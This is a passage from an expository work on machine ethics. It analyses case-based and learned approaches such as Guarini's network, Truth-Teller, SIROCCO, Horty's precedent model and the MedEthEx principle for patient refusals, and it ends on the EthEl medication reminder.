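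Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, offer programmers a compromise. In their model every reason has a default weight, which other facts can change. An undercutter reduces the weight to zero, an attenuator lowers it and an amplifier raises it. For example, the fact that you stole the book is an undercutter because it cancels my reason to return the book to you but isn't itself a reason for or against anything. The case of the sedated patient needs both an undercutter, which cancels the reason her calm provided, and a new reason for waiting. Alcaraz and colleagues think Ross's theory can probably do without these modifiers but particularist theories will need them. The drawback is that someone has to say, for every case, which facts are reasons and which facts affect them. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that professional ethicists could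 do this.

### Guarini's neural network

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how a person could learn morality from cases without learning principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested this idea in a 2006 article on classifying and reclassifying moral cases. He used a simple recurrent network, which takes in a description one piece at a time and keeps a trace of the earlier pieces. Each case described one person killing another or letting another die, with a motive and a consequence, and each training case was labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Guarini gave the network no rule about killing or about whether killing is worse than letting die. After training, it gave plausible answers for a variety of new cases.

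This supports Dancy up to a point. Guarini concluded that a system can classify cases without consulting any explicit principle, but he thought reclassifying them was different. People who suspect that they have misjudged a case often look for a second case that differs from it in one respect, and ask whether that difference could justify a different answer. When they state the difference and explain why it matters, they have something very like a principle. A trainer could change a label and retrain the network, but the network could not work out for itself that a label was wrong. Guarini argued that a machine unable to question its initial training would need trainers who never made mistakes.

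The network's task was also easier than judging everyday moral cases, because Guarini had already reduced each case to an agent, a victim, a motive and a consequence. The network didn't have to pick out the relevant details itself. It also gave no reasons for its answers, so by Susan Anderson's standard, people would have no grounds for accepting it as ethical.

### Truth-Teller

Eleven years before Guarini's article, McLaren and Ashley (1995), two computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh, had taken up casuistry with a program whose reasons anyone could read. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* starts from a procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. It begins by identifying the relevant principles and duties, the options, and the morally important ways in which cases of this type differ. The next step is to find, for each option, a paradigm case in which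 it would be justified, and the last is to ask which paradigm the present case most resembles. Truth-Teller makes only the kind of comparison the last step requires. It takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a few paragraphs on how they are alike and different.

In one of its dilemmas, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

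Truth-Teller can't read these stories. It needs a structured description that identifies the person who must decide, the person who would hear the truth and anyone else affected. The description also gives their relationships, which come from a list of about 80, the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. Every reason belongs somewhere in a hierarchy based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top. Victor and Terry have these reasons:

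| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling | the client's right to know what he is buying; his right to know that Victor is inexperienced; avoiding some unknown harm to him later; goodwill that may benefit Victor | setting an example of honesty for children; fairness under the rules of the game |
| For silence | money; professional status | a competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

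The program first aligns the two descriptions. It pairs the client's right to know with the rules of baseball because both reasons come under fairness in the hierarchy. Nothing in Victor's case corresponds to Terry's wish to set an example, so the program marks that wish as a difference.

The program then labels each reason's strength by how critical the consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, whether the reason is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of the other labels and behind on none. Clients place a lot of trust in lawyers, while a coach has only an ordinary duty to the players on other teams, so fairness is a stronger reason for Victor than for Terry. If the consequences were equally critical but one reason involved more trust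 and the other were more altruistic, the program would rank neither above the other because, like Ross, it has no formula for trading one consideration against another.

Next, the program classifies the comparison as one of five kinds, which determines what it presents first. Victor and Terry share general reasons on both sides, so it treats their dilemmas as comparable and starts with the similarities. In Josh's dilemma, a wanted murderer has asked him for the address of the murderer's own last surviving ex-wife. Because a life depends on Josh's answer, the program starts with that difference when it compares him with Victor, and leaves out any argument about which of the two has the better case for honesty.

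Finally, the program turns the result into English. For Victor and Terry, it gives arguments on both sides but doesn't say what either man should do. Victor may have the stronger case for telling the truth because his client relies on him. Terry may have the stronger case because children will learn from what he does, silence would gain his team little, and his motives are unselfish and principled. The argument about motives is strange. Victor's hope of earning goodwill gives him another reason to be honest, yet the program counts it against him in the comparison because it makes his motives less pure. Ross would have objected, since he kept the rightness of an act separate from the goodness of its motive.

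McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's output from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. Most of the texts compared randomly selected pairs of cases. A medical ethics graduate student and a law professor wrote two more. The graders knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones. In a second round, they graded, as a set, five comparisons of Victor with other people.

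| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 texts by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 texts by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 texts by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts beat the weaker human text on all three counts. But two human texts are too few for a serious comparison, and they didn't cover the same pairs of cases as the program's. McLaren and Ashley said as much, and claimed only that the program was somewhat successful. (Strong was one of the five graders, so the inventor of the procedure was helping to judge a program inspired by it.)

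The graders' complaints are more useful than the averages. Several said the program's output had no "what if" questions, meaning that it didn't cover how the argument would change if the facts were different. Graders also tended to question matches made high up in the program's hierarchy. For example, the program matched professional status with financial gain because both produce a benefit, and one grader objected. The two reasons are alike under the hierarchy, but this grader evidently didn't accept that part of it.

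### SIROCCO

Someone has to choose the two cases that Truth-Teller compares, but a person with a new problem may first need help finding relevant past cases. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) described a program that finds them for engineers and engineering students. The cases came from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which publishes opinions on dilemmas and cites the society's code and its own earlier opinions.

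In one of the board's cases, tenants sue the owner of their building over defects that make it unpleasant to live in. The owner's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect it. The engineer finds structural faults that the tenants haven't mentioned and that he thinks put them in immediate danger. The lawyer tells him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he does. The board held that he had acted unethically.

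The code requires engineers to protect public safety and also to respect a client's confidences, but neither provision settles which one governs a report on a dangerous building. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, doubts that anyone can define such principles well enough to deduce answers from them, because the principles are abstract and the facts are concrete. But when the board explains a decision, it ties a principle to particular facts, in this case an engineer's discovery of a danger and his silence about it. McLaren calls the collection of such links an extensional definition of the principle. It defines the principle by its instances, as one might define "planet" by listing the planets. Unlike that list, the list of occasions for protecting public safety grows with each decision.

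SIROCCO puts these links to work as follows:

1. A user writes out the new case as a sequence of events in a limited formal language, with a web tool that helps different people to describe similar events in the same way.
2. The program makes a quick search for stored cases with similar facts.
3. It compares the best candidates more closely, matching the people and the order in which things happened. An engineer who reports a danger before anyone asks him to keep quiet is in a different position from one who reports it afterwards.
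4. It looks at which facts the board tied to which principles in those cases, and suggests the code provisions and past decisions that seem relevant to the new one.

The user gets a list of provisions and cases, but no verdict. In the case of the engineer and the unsafe building, a useful list would include both public safety and confidentiality, and the user would still have to choose between them. McLaren left that decision to the user because he thought ethical problems were too ill-defined for a program to decide. The Andersons went further in medicine with MedEthEx, which uses a learned principle to choose an action.

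McLaren tested whether the links made a difference by comparing SIROCCO with a version that didn't use them. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. These are good tests of the idea of extensional definition, since removing the links made the results worse. They are less informative about ethics, because SIROCCO was scored against what the board had cited, so suggesting a relevant provision that the board had overlooked counted as a mistake.

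### Precedent and the ranking of reasons

Judges in common-law countries also work from past decisions, but those decisions can bind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where it does so because they are similar. SIROCCO's suggestions work like analogies, which a user can accept or reject. A machine that had to act without consulting anyone would need something closer to precedent.

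Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent is a court's decision about how the reasons in its own case balanced out, rather than a rule. Later courts must treat that decision as correct, but they may distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it when the new case differs in some important way. Lamond's argument is that rules in the ordinary sense can't be set aside so easily. John Horty, a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, turned Lamond's idea into a formal model. Horty (2011) wrote in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* that the law has to constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom to respond to new circumstances.

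In Horty's model, a decided case consists of the reasons on each side, the outcome and the reasons on which the court relied. If L is the set of reasons on the losing side and R is the set on which the court relied, the decision implies that R outweighs L. Any set Z of reasons on the winning side that contains R therefore outweighs any set W drawn from L, written W < Z. A court may decide a new case for one side only if the rankings this would create don't contradict those from earlier cases, so that W < Z and Z < W never both hold.

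The hospital's file of refusals can work the same way. The possible reasons for accepting a refusal are that a competent adult made it (c) and that she has weighed the matter for weeks (w). The possible reasons for trying again are that the refusal rests on a mistake (m) and that the treatment would prevent serious harm (h).

The first case in the file is that of the man who misread the leaflet. His refusal (c) was a reason to accept his decision, while his mistake (m) and the risk of harm (h) were reasons to try again. A nurse tried again because of the mistake. Her decision ranks both {m} and {m, h} above {c}. It doesn't rank {h} above {c}, because she didn't rely on the risk of harm alone. Her decision therefore doesn't permit anyone to press patients to reconsider only because they are at risk of harm.

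The next case is the woman with the false belief about walking, and the reasons are again c against m and h. If the machine accepted her refusal because she is competent, it would rank {c} above {m} and contradict the decision in the nurse's case, so it has to go back and talk to her.

In the case of the woman who has thought about it for weeks, c and w are on one side and h is on the other. Nothing in the file ranks one side above the other, so the machine may decide either way, though a cautious designer would have it ask the staff. If the staff accept her refusal because she has weighed it so carefully, the file will then also rank {w} above {h}.

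A fourth patient has also thought about it for weeks, but has been mistaken about the side effects all along. All four reasons apply, and the file permits either outcome. The staff can accept her refusal because she has weighed the matter, or try again because she is mistaken. They can't accept it merely because she is competent, since the nurse's decision ranks a mistake above competence, or try again merely because of the harm, since the decision about the third patient ranks careful thought above harm. If they accept, they have distinguished the nurse's precedent, and the machine must follow the new ranking, {w} above {m}, when it meets another patient like her.

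Horty gave this process a social interpretation in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015). In his view, courts build up a shared ranking of reasons, each adding a little as its own cases require. Lawyers often describe courts differently, as keeping the old rules and adding exceptions to fit new cases. Horty proved that the two accounts are equivalent. In his model, a court that may modify rules only in ways that fit the earlier decisions has just as much freedom as a court that must respect the ranking.

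Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms in this way. Canavotto (2023) called this a hybrid approach in a talk, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, and used the example of a robot childminder. Parents could hardly write a complete set of rules for a childminder, but they can say that this evening the homework matters more than the film, and why. The robot could add their reason to its file, along with decisions by the other parent or a grandmother. If a new decision contradicted an old one, the robot could point out the conflict.

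Any system of this kind needs a source for its ranking of reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes an artificial moral agent that uses an earlier logic of Horty's, in which default rules of the form "if X, then Y" have a fixed order of priority. With precedent, the order can be derived from decisions without anyone ranking the reasons in advance. This conflicts with Ross less than it may seem to. He saw no general rules for ranking duties, but a ranking of the particular reasons that have conflicted in decided cases claims much less than a general rule would.

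The model has serious limits. A machine with only a few cases on file can seldom use them to settle a new one. Even a full file may not determine how reasons combine. If careful thought outweighs harm in one case and family distress in another, those cases don't settle whether it outweighs both together. Alcaraz and colleagues make a similar criticism of Horty's default logic, which ranks reasons without giving them weights to add. Each reason in the model also always favours the same side, so the sedated patient's calm is as much a problem here as it is for a list of duties.

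If the hospital had asked for advice on the design, I would worry more about bad decisions than about silence. A later court has to treat the earlier decision as correct, so if the first nurse was wrong, a machine that follows precedent will keep repeating the mistake. Horty's defence of precedent appeals to the value of social coordination, and a hospital may well want its staff to treat similar patients alike. But someone who wants the machine to get the answer right needs a way to reopen old cases, and Guarini thought we need principles to reclassify them.

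### What makes two cases alike

Critics of casuistry have long objected that it tacitly relies on the principles it claims to do without. Any two patients are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. The leaflet case resembles that of the woman with the false belief because both patients refused by mistake, and it doesn't matter that both refused on a Tuesday. But deciding which of these similarities matters requires a general view about refusals. Beauchamp and Childress argue that we can't learn anything about one case from another unless some norm connects the two.

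A casuist can accept that general statements are useful but deny that moral judgement starts from them. Jonsen and Toulmin compare moral judgement with diagnosis. A doctor learns what measles looks like from typical patients, then recognises it in others, and may be surer that a child has measles than of any definition she could give. On this view, moral maxims summarise what people have learned from cases, and people go back to the cases when a maxim gives a strange result. Toulmin's account of the commissioners fits this view, since they could see that two experiments were alike without agreeing on a theory of why.

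I find this convincing about people, but it doesn't help a program much, because a program has no trained eye to rely on. McLaren and Ashley had to give Truth-Teller a hierarchy with four general reasons at the top, and when the ethicists complained about its matches, they were complaining about that hierarchy. SIROCCO depends on a language for describing events and on the board's opinion of which facts mattered. Horty's model takes as given the list of reasons and the side each one favours. So the objection succeeds against these programs on relevance. It doesn't show that they also need a principle for ranking the reasons, and Horty's model gets its ranking from decisions alone.

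Alcaraz and colleagues generated artificial cases from a network of reasons, undercutters and modifiers. They estimated the weights from 200 solved cases with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of guesses by selection and random change. With 50 considerations, the program then predicted the right actions in roughly 90% or more of new cases. When they skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight, the program had a list of reasons but no ranking of them, and it still got between 62% and 73% right, depending on how the weights combined. However, the same network had produced both the cases and the correct answers, so the program started with a perfect account of what mattered. Hospitals have no such account, so the percentages don't show how well the method would do with real patients.

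The casuist can also reply that a file of cases can show that the list of reasons is incomplete. This reply suits a machine better than the appeal to trained perception. Suppose the hospital had never recorded how long patients think about a refusal. Its file would eventually contain two women with the same reasons on each side, where the staff had gone back to one and left the other alone. In Horty's model these decisions contradict each other, and a program can detect the contradiction. Either the staff made a mistake or the women differed in some way that the file doesn't record. The program can't determine which, and it can't supply the missing reason, but it can show both cases to a nurse who remembers that one of the women had been thinking about her refusal since the spring.

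## Learning how duties outweigh each other: MedEthEx, 2004 to 2006

A hospital's staff can use a file of decided cases to see where their decisions conflict, but they won't find in it a general statement of when one reason outweighs another. The Andersons wanted such a statement. In 2006, they and the computer scientist Chris Armen reported that a program called MedEthEx had derived one from four cases of patients who refuse treatment. The Andersons had first written two simpler programs, whose faults explain much of MedEthEx's design.

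### Jeremy

Anderson and Anderson date the first program, Jeremy, to a workshop in 2004. It applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which they chose because Bentham had described ethics as a kind of arithmetic. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the user describes each possible action and names everyone it would affect. For each person, the user rates the pleasure on a five-level scale, scored in whole points from −2 ("very displeasurable") to 2 ("very pleasurable"), and its likelihood as "very likely" (0.8), "somewhat likely" (0.5) or "not very likely" (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

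Suppose a patient who refuses treatment has a worried husband. Trying again to persuade her would very likely annoy her somewhat (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) and is somewhat likely to make him very happy (2 × 0.5 = 1), so the total is 0.2. Accepting her refusal would very likely please her somewhat (0.8) and is somewhat likely to make him very unhappy (−1), so the total is −0.2. Jeremy therefore recommends trying again. If the couple have a daughter who feels as her father does, the totals become 1.2 and −1.2. Jeremy has no input for whose body would be treated.

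Anderson, Anderson and Armen thought that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, since it would calculate strictly, favour nobody and consider every action on the list. They objected to the theory itself. They wanted a theory that never contradicts itself, gives an answer in every dilemma, is possible to follow and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Utilitarianism meets the first three requirements, but most ethicists think it fails the fourth because it can justify sacrificing one person for the good of others. The fourth requirement tests a theory against the intuitions of ethicists, whereas Ross had relied on those of thoughtful people in general.

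They kept one method from Jeremy, which was to combine how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects into a single number. They later used this method to grade how far an action satisfies or violates a duty.

### W.D.

The second program, W.D., encoded Ross's seven duties. According to the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, it picked the act with the best weighted sum over those duties. The calculation therefore included promises and past wrongs, but it required a weight for each duty.

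Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, describe a conflict in which the weights matter. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend rings to say that her car has broken down, and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Suppose we grade cleaning the gutters 2 for fidelity, −1 for gratitude and 1 for beneficence, and helping the friend −2, 1 and 2. If all three duties have the same weight, cleaning the gutters scores 2 and helping the friend scores 1. If gratitude and beneficence count double, cleaning the gutters still scores 2, but helping the friend scores 4.

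Ross offered no way to choose between these weightings, since he left conflicts to the judgement of the person facing them. The Andersons and Armen worried that people would use this freedom to rationalise whatever they wanted to do. They concluded that without a decision procedure his theory could fail all four of their tests, even consistency, because an action may be right according to one duty and wrong according to another. The charge of inconsistency is unfair to Ross, because he didn't treat a prima facie duty as a verdict on the whole act.

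### Three duties and two options

For MedEthEx, the team moved from Ross's general list to the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress. They chose medicine because it had fewer duties to handle, Susan Anderson already worked in medical ethics, and they believed that ethicists agreed more often there than in other applied fields. They narrowed the task to their standard example, in which a competent adult refuses treatment and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Justice doesn't arise in this dilemma as they framed it, so three duties remain.

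MedEthEx grades each option on each duty with a whole number between −2 and 2:

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | 0, 1 or 2, for preventing no harm, some harm or severe harm | 0, −1 or −2, for letting that harm happen |
| Beneficence | 0, 1 or 2, for no improvement, some improvement or a large improvement in quality of life | 0, −1 or −2, for losing that improvement |
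| Respect for autonomy | −1 | 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous, 1 if it isn't |

A refusal is fully autonomous if it meets three conditions. The patient must sufficiently understand the situation and the consequences of refusing. The decision must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or lack of money. It must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears or values that are likely to change.

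Trying again to change a patient's mind scores −1 for autonomy whether or not her refusal is fully autonomous, though it might seem worse to press a woman who has thought about her refusal for weeks than one who has misunderstood her condition. The difference affects only the score for accepting the refusal, which reflects how much respect the worker shows by doing so. The team reserved −2 for forcing treatment on someone, which neither option involves.

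The program uses three levels of preventable harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. It treats two patients with the same three levels as the same case, even if they differ in other ways.

### The four training cases

The team gave MedEthEx the right answer for four of the eighteen.

In the first case, a patient with an infection refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept his decision, since he understands it and it concerns his own body.

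The second patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a drug that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His refusal isn't fully autonomous, but the drug would do him so little good that the doctor should accept his refusal.

In the third case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him to accept treatment.

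The fourth patient has a large noncancerous growth on his face, and people have repeatedly rejected him because of it. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he believes being an outcast is his lot in life. The doctor is convinced he is depressed and that the operation could transform his life, so she should try again.

A duty differential is the right action's grade on a duty minus the other action's grade. For the religious patient, accepting scores −2 for nonmaleficence and trying again scores 2, so the differential is −4. A negative number means that the duty favours the action the worker should not take. The four cases have these differentials:

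| Case | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Religious refusal of an antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. False rumours about a drug | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Denial of cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Growth on the face | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The answers came from the project's own ethicist and from *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book on decisions for patients by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Anderson and colleagues cite ten pages of the book and write that their ethicist's views "reflect a general consensus". Three years later, Anderson and Anderson named only Buchanan and Brock, and said they believed bioethicists agreed on these answers. They may well be right, because none of the four verdicts is surprising. But they report no poll of bioethicists, so the consensus in this experiment is an assumption about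 what other ethicists would have said.

### What MedEthEx learned

The program had to define a relation, "supersedes", that holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. It used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The four cases were the positive examples, and the team made four negative ones by swapping the actions in each pair, which reverses the sign of every differential. For example, swapping the actions in case 1 gives (4, 4, −3), and the program must not rank pressing the religious patient as preferable.

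The program starts by assuming that every action is preferable to every other, then adds restrictions until the negative examples no longer fit. Its rules consist of clauses, each setting a minimum for the three differentials. An action is preferable if it meets all three minimums in any one clause. MedEthEx learned four:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | What it means for a refusal |
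|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept if the refusal is fully autonomous |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Accept if there is no preventable harm and at most a modest benefit to lose |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and there is any preventable harm |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 | Try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the patient would lose a large benefit |

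Since −4 is the lowest possible differential, a minimum of −4 is no restriction at all.

The third clause shows how the program generalises. The clause must cover case 3, the man who denies his cancer, with differentials of (2, 2, −2). It must also exclude case 2 with the actions swapped, which gives (0, 2, −2). These two differ only on nonmaleficence, so the program requires at least 1 there, which also excludes the swapped versions of cases 3 and 4. To exclude the swapped version of case 1, the program also requires at least −2 for autonomy. No cases are then left to exclude, so the program puts no restriction on beneficence, because it favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible.

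Anderson and colleagues state the result in words: a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence, and otherwise accept it. Under the third clause, the worker should try again with the patient who has the false belief about walking, whose treatment would spare her serious harm. Under the first clause, the worker should accept the refusal of the woman who has thought about it for weeks. A person can read the principle, apply it without a computer and argue with it, as Rawls required of an explication.

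Ross's duties can always be outweighed, but under the first clause no amount of harm or lost benefit can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal in this dilemma. The program has therefore learned an absolute rule for half of the eighteen cases, much like the first hospital's rule to accept every refusal by a competent adult.

Anderson and colleagues also say that the principle supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence is stricter than beneficence, because any preventable harm justifies challenging a patient's refusal, whereas a lost benefit does so only if it is large. The support is weak, because Ross was talking about injuring people, whereas a doctor who accepts a refusal allows an illness to harm the patient. The two duties also never conflict in this dilemma, because challenging the refusal can only prevent harm and bring benefit.

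They do conflict in other medical decisions, and there the four clauses can contradict each other. Suppose one option prevents some harm but loses a large benefit, the other does the reverse, and the two are equal on autonomy. The first option's differentials, (2, −4, 0), satisfy the third clause, which makes it preferable to the second. But the second option's differentials, (−2, 4, 0), satisfy the fourth clause, which makes it preferable to the first. Anderson and colleagues planned to try the principle on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, but they would have needed more training cases for any dilemma of this kind.

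### Could fixed weights do the same job?

Learning the weights would have been the obvious remedy if W.D. had lacked only the right ones. Anderson and colleagues chose logical clauses instead, partly because they thought that "linear weights", meaning one fixed number per duty, couldn't express how the duties relate. They don't prove this in their article, but it can be proved from the four training cases.

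Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The total for each case is the sum of its differentials, each multiplied by its weight. If the weights are right, this total must be positive in every case, because each differential measures the advantage of the right action. The sum of these totals must also be positive.

- Twice case 2 plus case 4 is (0, −4, 4) + (0, 4, −2) = (0, 0, 2). The total is 2a, so a must be positive.
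- Case 1 plus twice case 3 is (−4, −4, 3) + (4, 4, −4) = (0, 0, −1). The total is −a, so a must be negative.

No number is both, so no fixed weights fit all four cases. In particular, adding up the grades doesn't work. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique by ethicists, describes EthEl, a later medication reminder system that uses the same principle, as if it added each option's three grades and chose the option with the larger total. Trying again with the religious patient would then score 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and accepting would score −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, so the machine would keep pressing him.

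But the proof depends on the numbers the team gave to autonomy. A fully autonomous refusal has a differential of 3 in favour of accepting, and any other refusal has 2. Nothing in the four stories shows that the first deserves one and a half times as much respect as the second. If we change the 3 to 9 and nothing else, weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy reproduce the principle's verdicts in all eighteen cases.

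A fully autonomous refusal now contributes 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 points in favour of accepting. Harm and lost benefit can contribute at most 4 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 12 points on the other side, so accepting wins in all nine of these cases. Any other refusal contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 points. A modest lost benefit contributes 2 points, which isn't enough to justify trying again, but a large one contributes 4, which is enough, and so does some preventable harm on its own. In these cases, accepting therefore wins only when there is no preventable harm and at most a modest benefit to lose, which matches the principle.

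Any number above 6 could replace 9, given suitable weights. To match the principle, 2a must be less than 2n, so that some harm can justify trying again, and less than 4b, so that a large lost benefit can too. Together, these conditions make 4n + 4b greater than 6a. A fully autonomous refusal must outweigh 4n + 4b, so its differential must be greater than 6.

A differential of 9 is off the team's scale, on which the largest possible is 4. But a differential of 4 for a fully autonomous refusal and 1 for any other also works, with weights of 7, 4 and 12. The team could get these differentials by grading trying again at −2 when it challenges a fully autonomous refusal and at 0 when it doesn't. It could then no longer reserve −2 for forced treatment, but it could record that badgering the first woman is worse than badgering the second.

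So the cases show that weights fail under one choice of numbers, made before any learning began, but not that duties combine in a way weights can't capture. The better argument for clauses is that they depend less on the exact numbers. A weighted sum treats a grade of 2 as exactly twice a grade of 1. In these eighteen cases, the clauses need only the order of the differentials, so stretching the scale for autonomy would move a threshold without changing any verdict. An ethicist can reasonably say that one violation is worse than another without knowing how many times worse it is.

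### How much did four cases settle?

Anderson and Anderson say that the correct answers to four cases enabled the computer to find a principle that gives the correct answers to the other fourteen. The first clause covers eight of those fourteen, the second covers one and the third covers five. (Anderson and colleagues write that the fourth clause covers the last remaining cases, but by that count none remain, and the program needs that clause only for the man with the growth on his face.)

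Most of the fourteen need no machine learning. If accepting is right for the religious patient, who will probably die, it must also be right for a patient whose refusal is just as autonomous but who has less to lose. In general, an action must be right if each of its differentials is at least as high as in a case where we already know the answer. Applying this test to the fourteen gives the following count:

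| Cases | Number | Why the answer follows |
|---|---|---|
| Other fully autonomous refusals | 8 | Accepting is at least as strong on every duty as in case 1 |
| Not fully autonomous, nothing to lose | 1 | Accepting is at least as strong on every duty as in case 2 |
| Not fully autonomous, with both preventable harm and lost benefit | 3 | Trying again is at least as strong on every duty as in case 3 |
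| Not fully autonomous, with preventable harm but no lost benefit | 2 | The answer doesn't follow from any training case |

Twelve of the fourteen therefore follow from the training cases and the assumption that satisfying a duty more fully can't make an action worse. A holist such as Dancy would question that assumption, but anyone who accepts Ross's theory already accepts it.

The last two cases differ only in whether the harm is severe. A patient with a dirty cut, for example, might refuse a tetanus injection because of a false rumour. The injection won't improve his life, but it may prevent a serious illness. Under the third clause, the doctor should try again, and few people would disagree. But the four training cases are equally consistent with a different principle, on which preventable harm justifies a challenge only if the patient would also lose some benefit. The program chose the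 first principle because its learning method favours clauses with fewer restrictions. That general rule gave a sensible answer here, but it isn't based on an ethical argument.

The answer for these two cases also depends on how the team coded the man who denies his cancer. They counted the same few months of life twice, as a harm because he would die sooner and as a lost benefit because he would miss a somewhat longer life. If they had counted the months only as a harm, trying again would have had differentials of (2, 0, −2), and all fourteen remaining cases would have followed without any generalisation. If they had counted them only as a lost benefit, the man would have had the same grades as the patient who believed the rumours but the opposite verdict, and no principle could have covered both.

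Anderson and Anderson think the principle was implicit in ethicists' judgements but had never been stated before. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* doubts that the machine deserves credit for a discovery, given how its makers built it. A person given the four verdicts could have worked out twelve of the other fourteen by hand, which supports that doubt. Even so, the program wrote the verdicts down as a short rule that anyone can test, which philosophers who rely on their judgement of each case seldom do.

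### What counts as fully autonomous

A health worker using MedEthEx answers questions about the patient rather than entering numbers. The program uses the answers to follow a kind of flow chart for each duty until it reaches a grade. The team built these charts from ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma. The program used the training cases only to learn how to get from the grades to a verdict.

In seven of the nine combinations of preventable harm and lost benefit, the verdict depends only on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The worker should accept the refusal if it is and try again if it isn't. In the other two, she should accept it either way. The training cases contributed the judgement that a fully autonomous refusal stands even when the patient will die. They also helped to determine when too little is at stake to justify challenging other refusals.

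The cases didn't teach the program how to recognise a fully autonomous refusal. The definition requires the patient to understand the situation well enough and to be sufficiently free of pressure, pain and irrational fear. Few people in hospital are entirely free of these, so someone has to decide how much is too much, which is most of what the worker wanted to know. There is also no intermediate grade, so a patient who understands everything but is slightly too worried about the anaesthetic to meet the standard gets the same grade as a man who denies that he has cancer. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think that a system that doesn't rely on intuitions can better explain when to respect autonomy.

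Religion raises the same difficulty. The first patient's beliefs count as part of a fully autonomous decision because he has held them for a long time. Someone who converted last month might hold values that are likely to change, which would lower the grade and reverse the verdict. The definition doesn't specify how long a patient must have held a belief for it to count.

In the fourth case, the doctor believes that the patient is refusing surgery on his face because he is depressed. If she is right, his refusal isn't fully autonomous, and under the fourth clause she should try again to change his mind. If he has thought calmly about his appearance and decided to live with it, she should accept his refusal under the first clause. MedEthEx can apply either clause correctly, but only after the doctor has decided whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

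## A general tool for ethicists, and a robot that uses it: GenEth, 2008 to 2019

MedEthEx advises a health worker who has already examined the patient and can answer its questions, but a robot in a care home has to choose its next action by itself, many times a day, as the facts change. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) addresses this problem with EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medication and can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, when they refuse.

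### EthEl

A patient who puts off a pill for ten minutes usually loses nothing, and a robot that reported him to a nurse for it would show little respect for his choice. After several hours, the same delay may be dangerous. EthEl therefore needs grades that change with time. The Andersons ran a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that an overseer first told it five things:

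- when the patient should take the medication
- the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable)
- how many hours that harm would take to occur
- the most good that the medication could do
- how many hours the patient could wait before losing that good

The robot used these to calculate how fast the grades for harm and benefit change, and it adjusted the grades of its actions as the hours passed.

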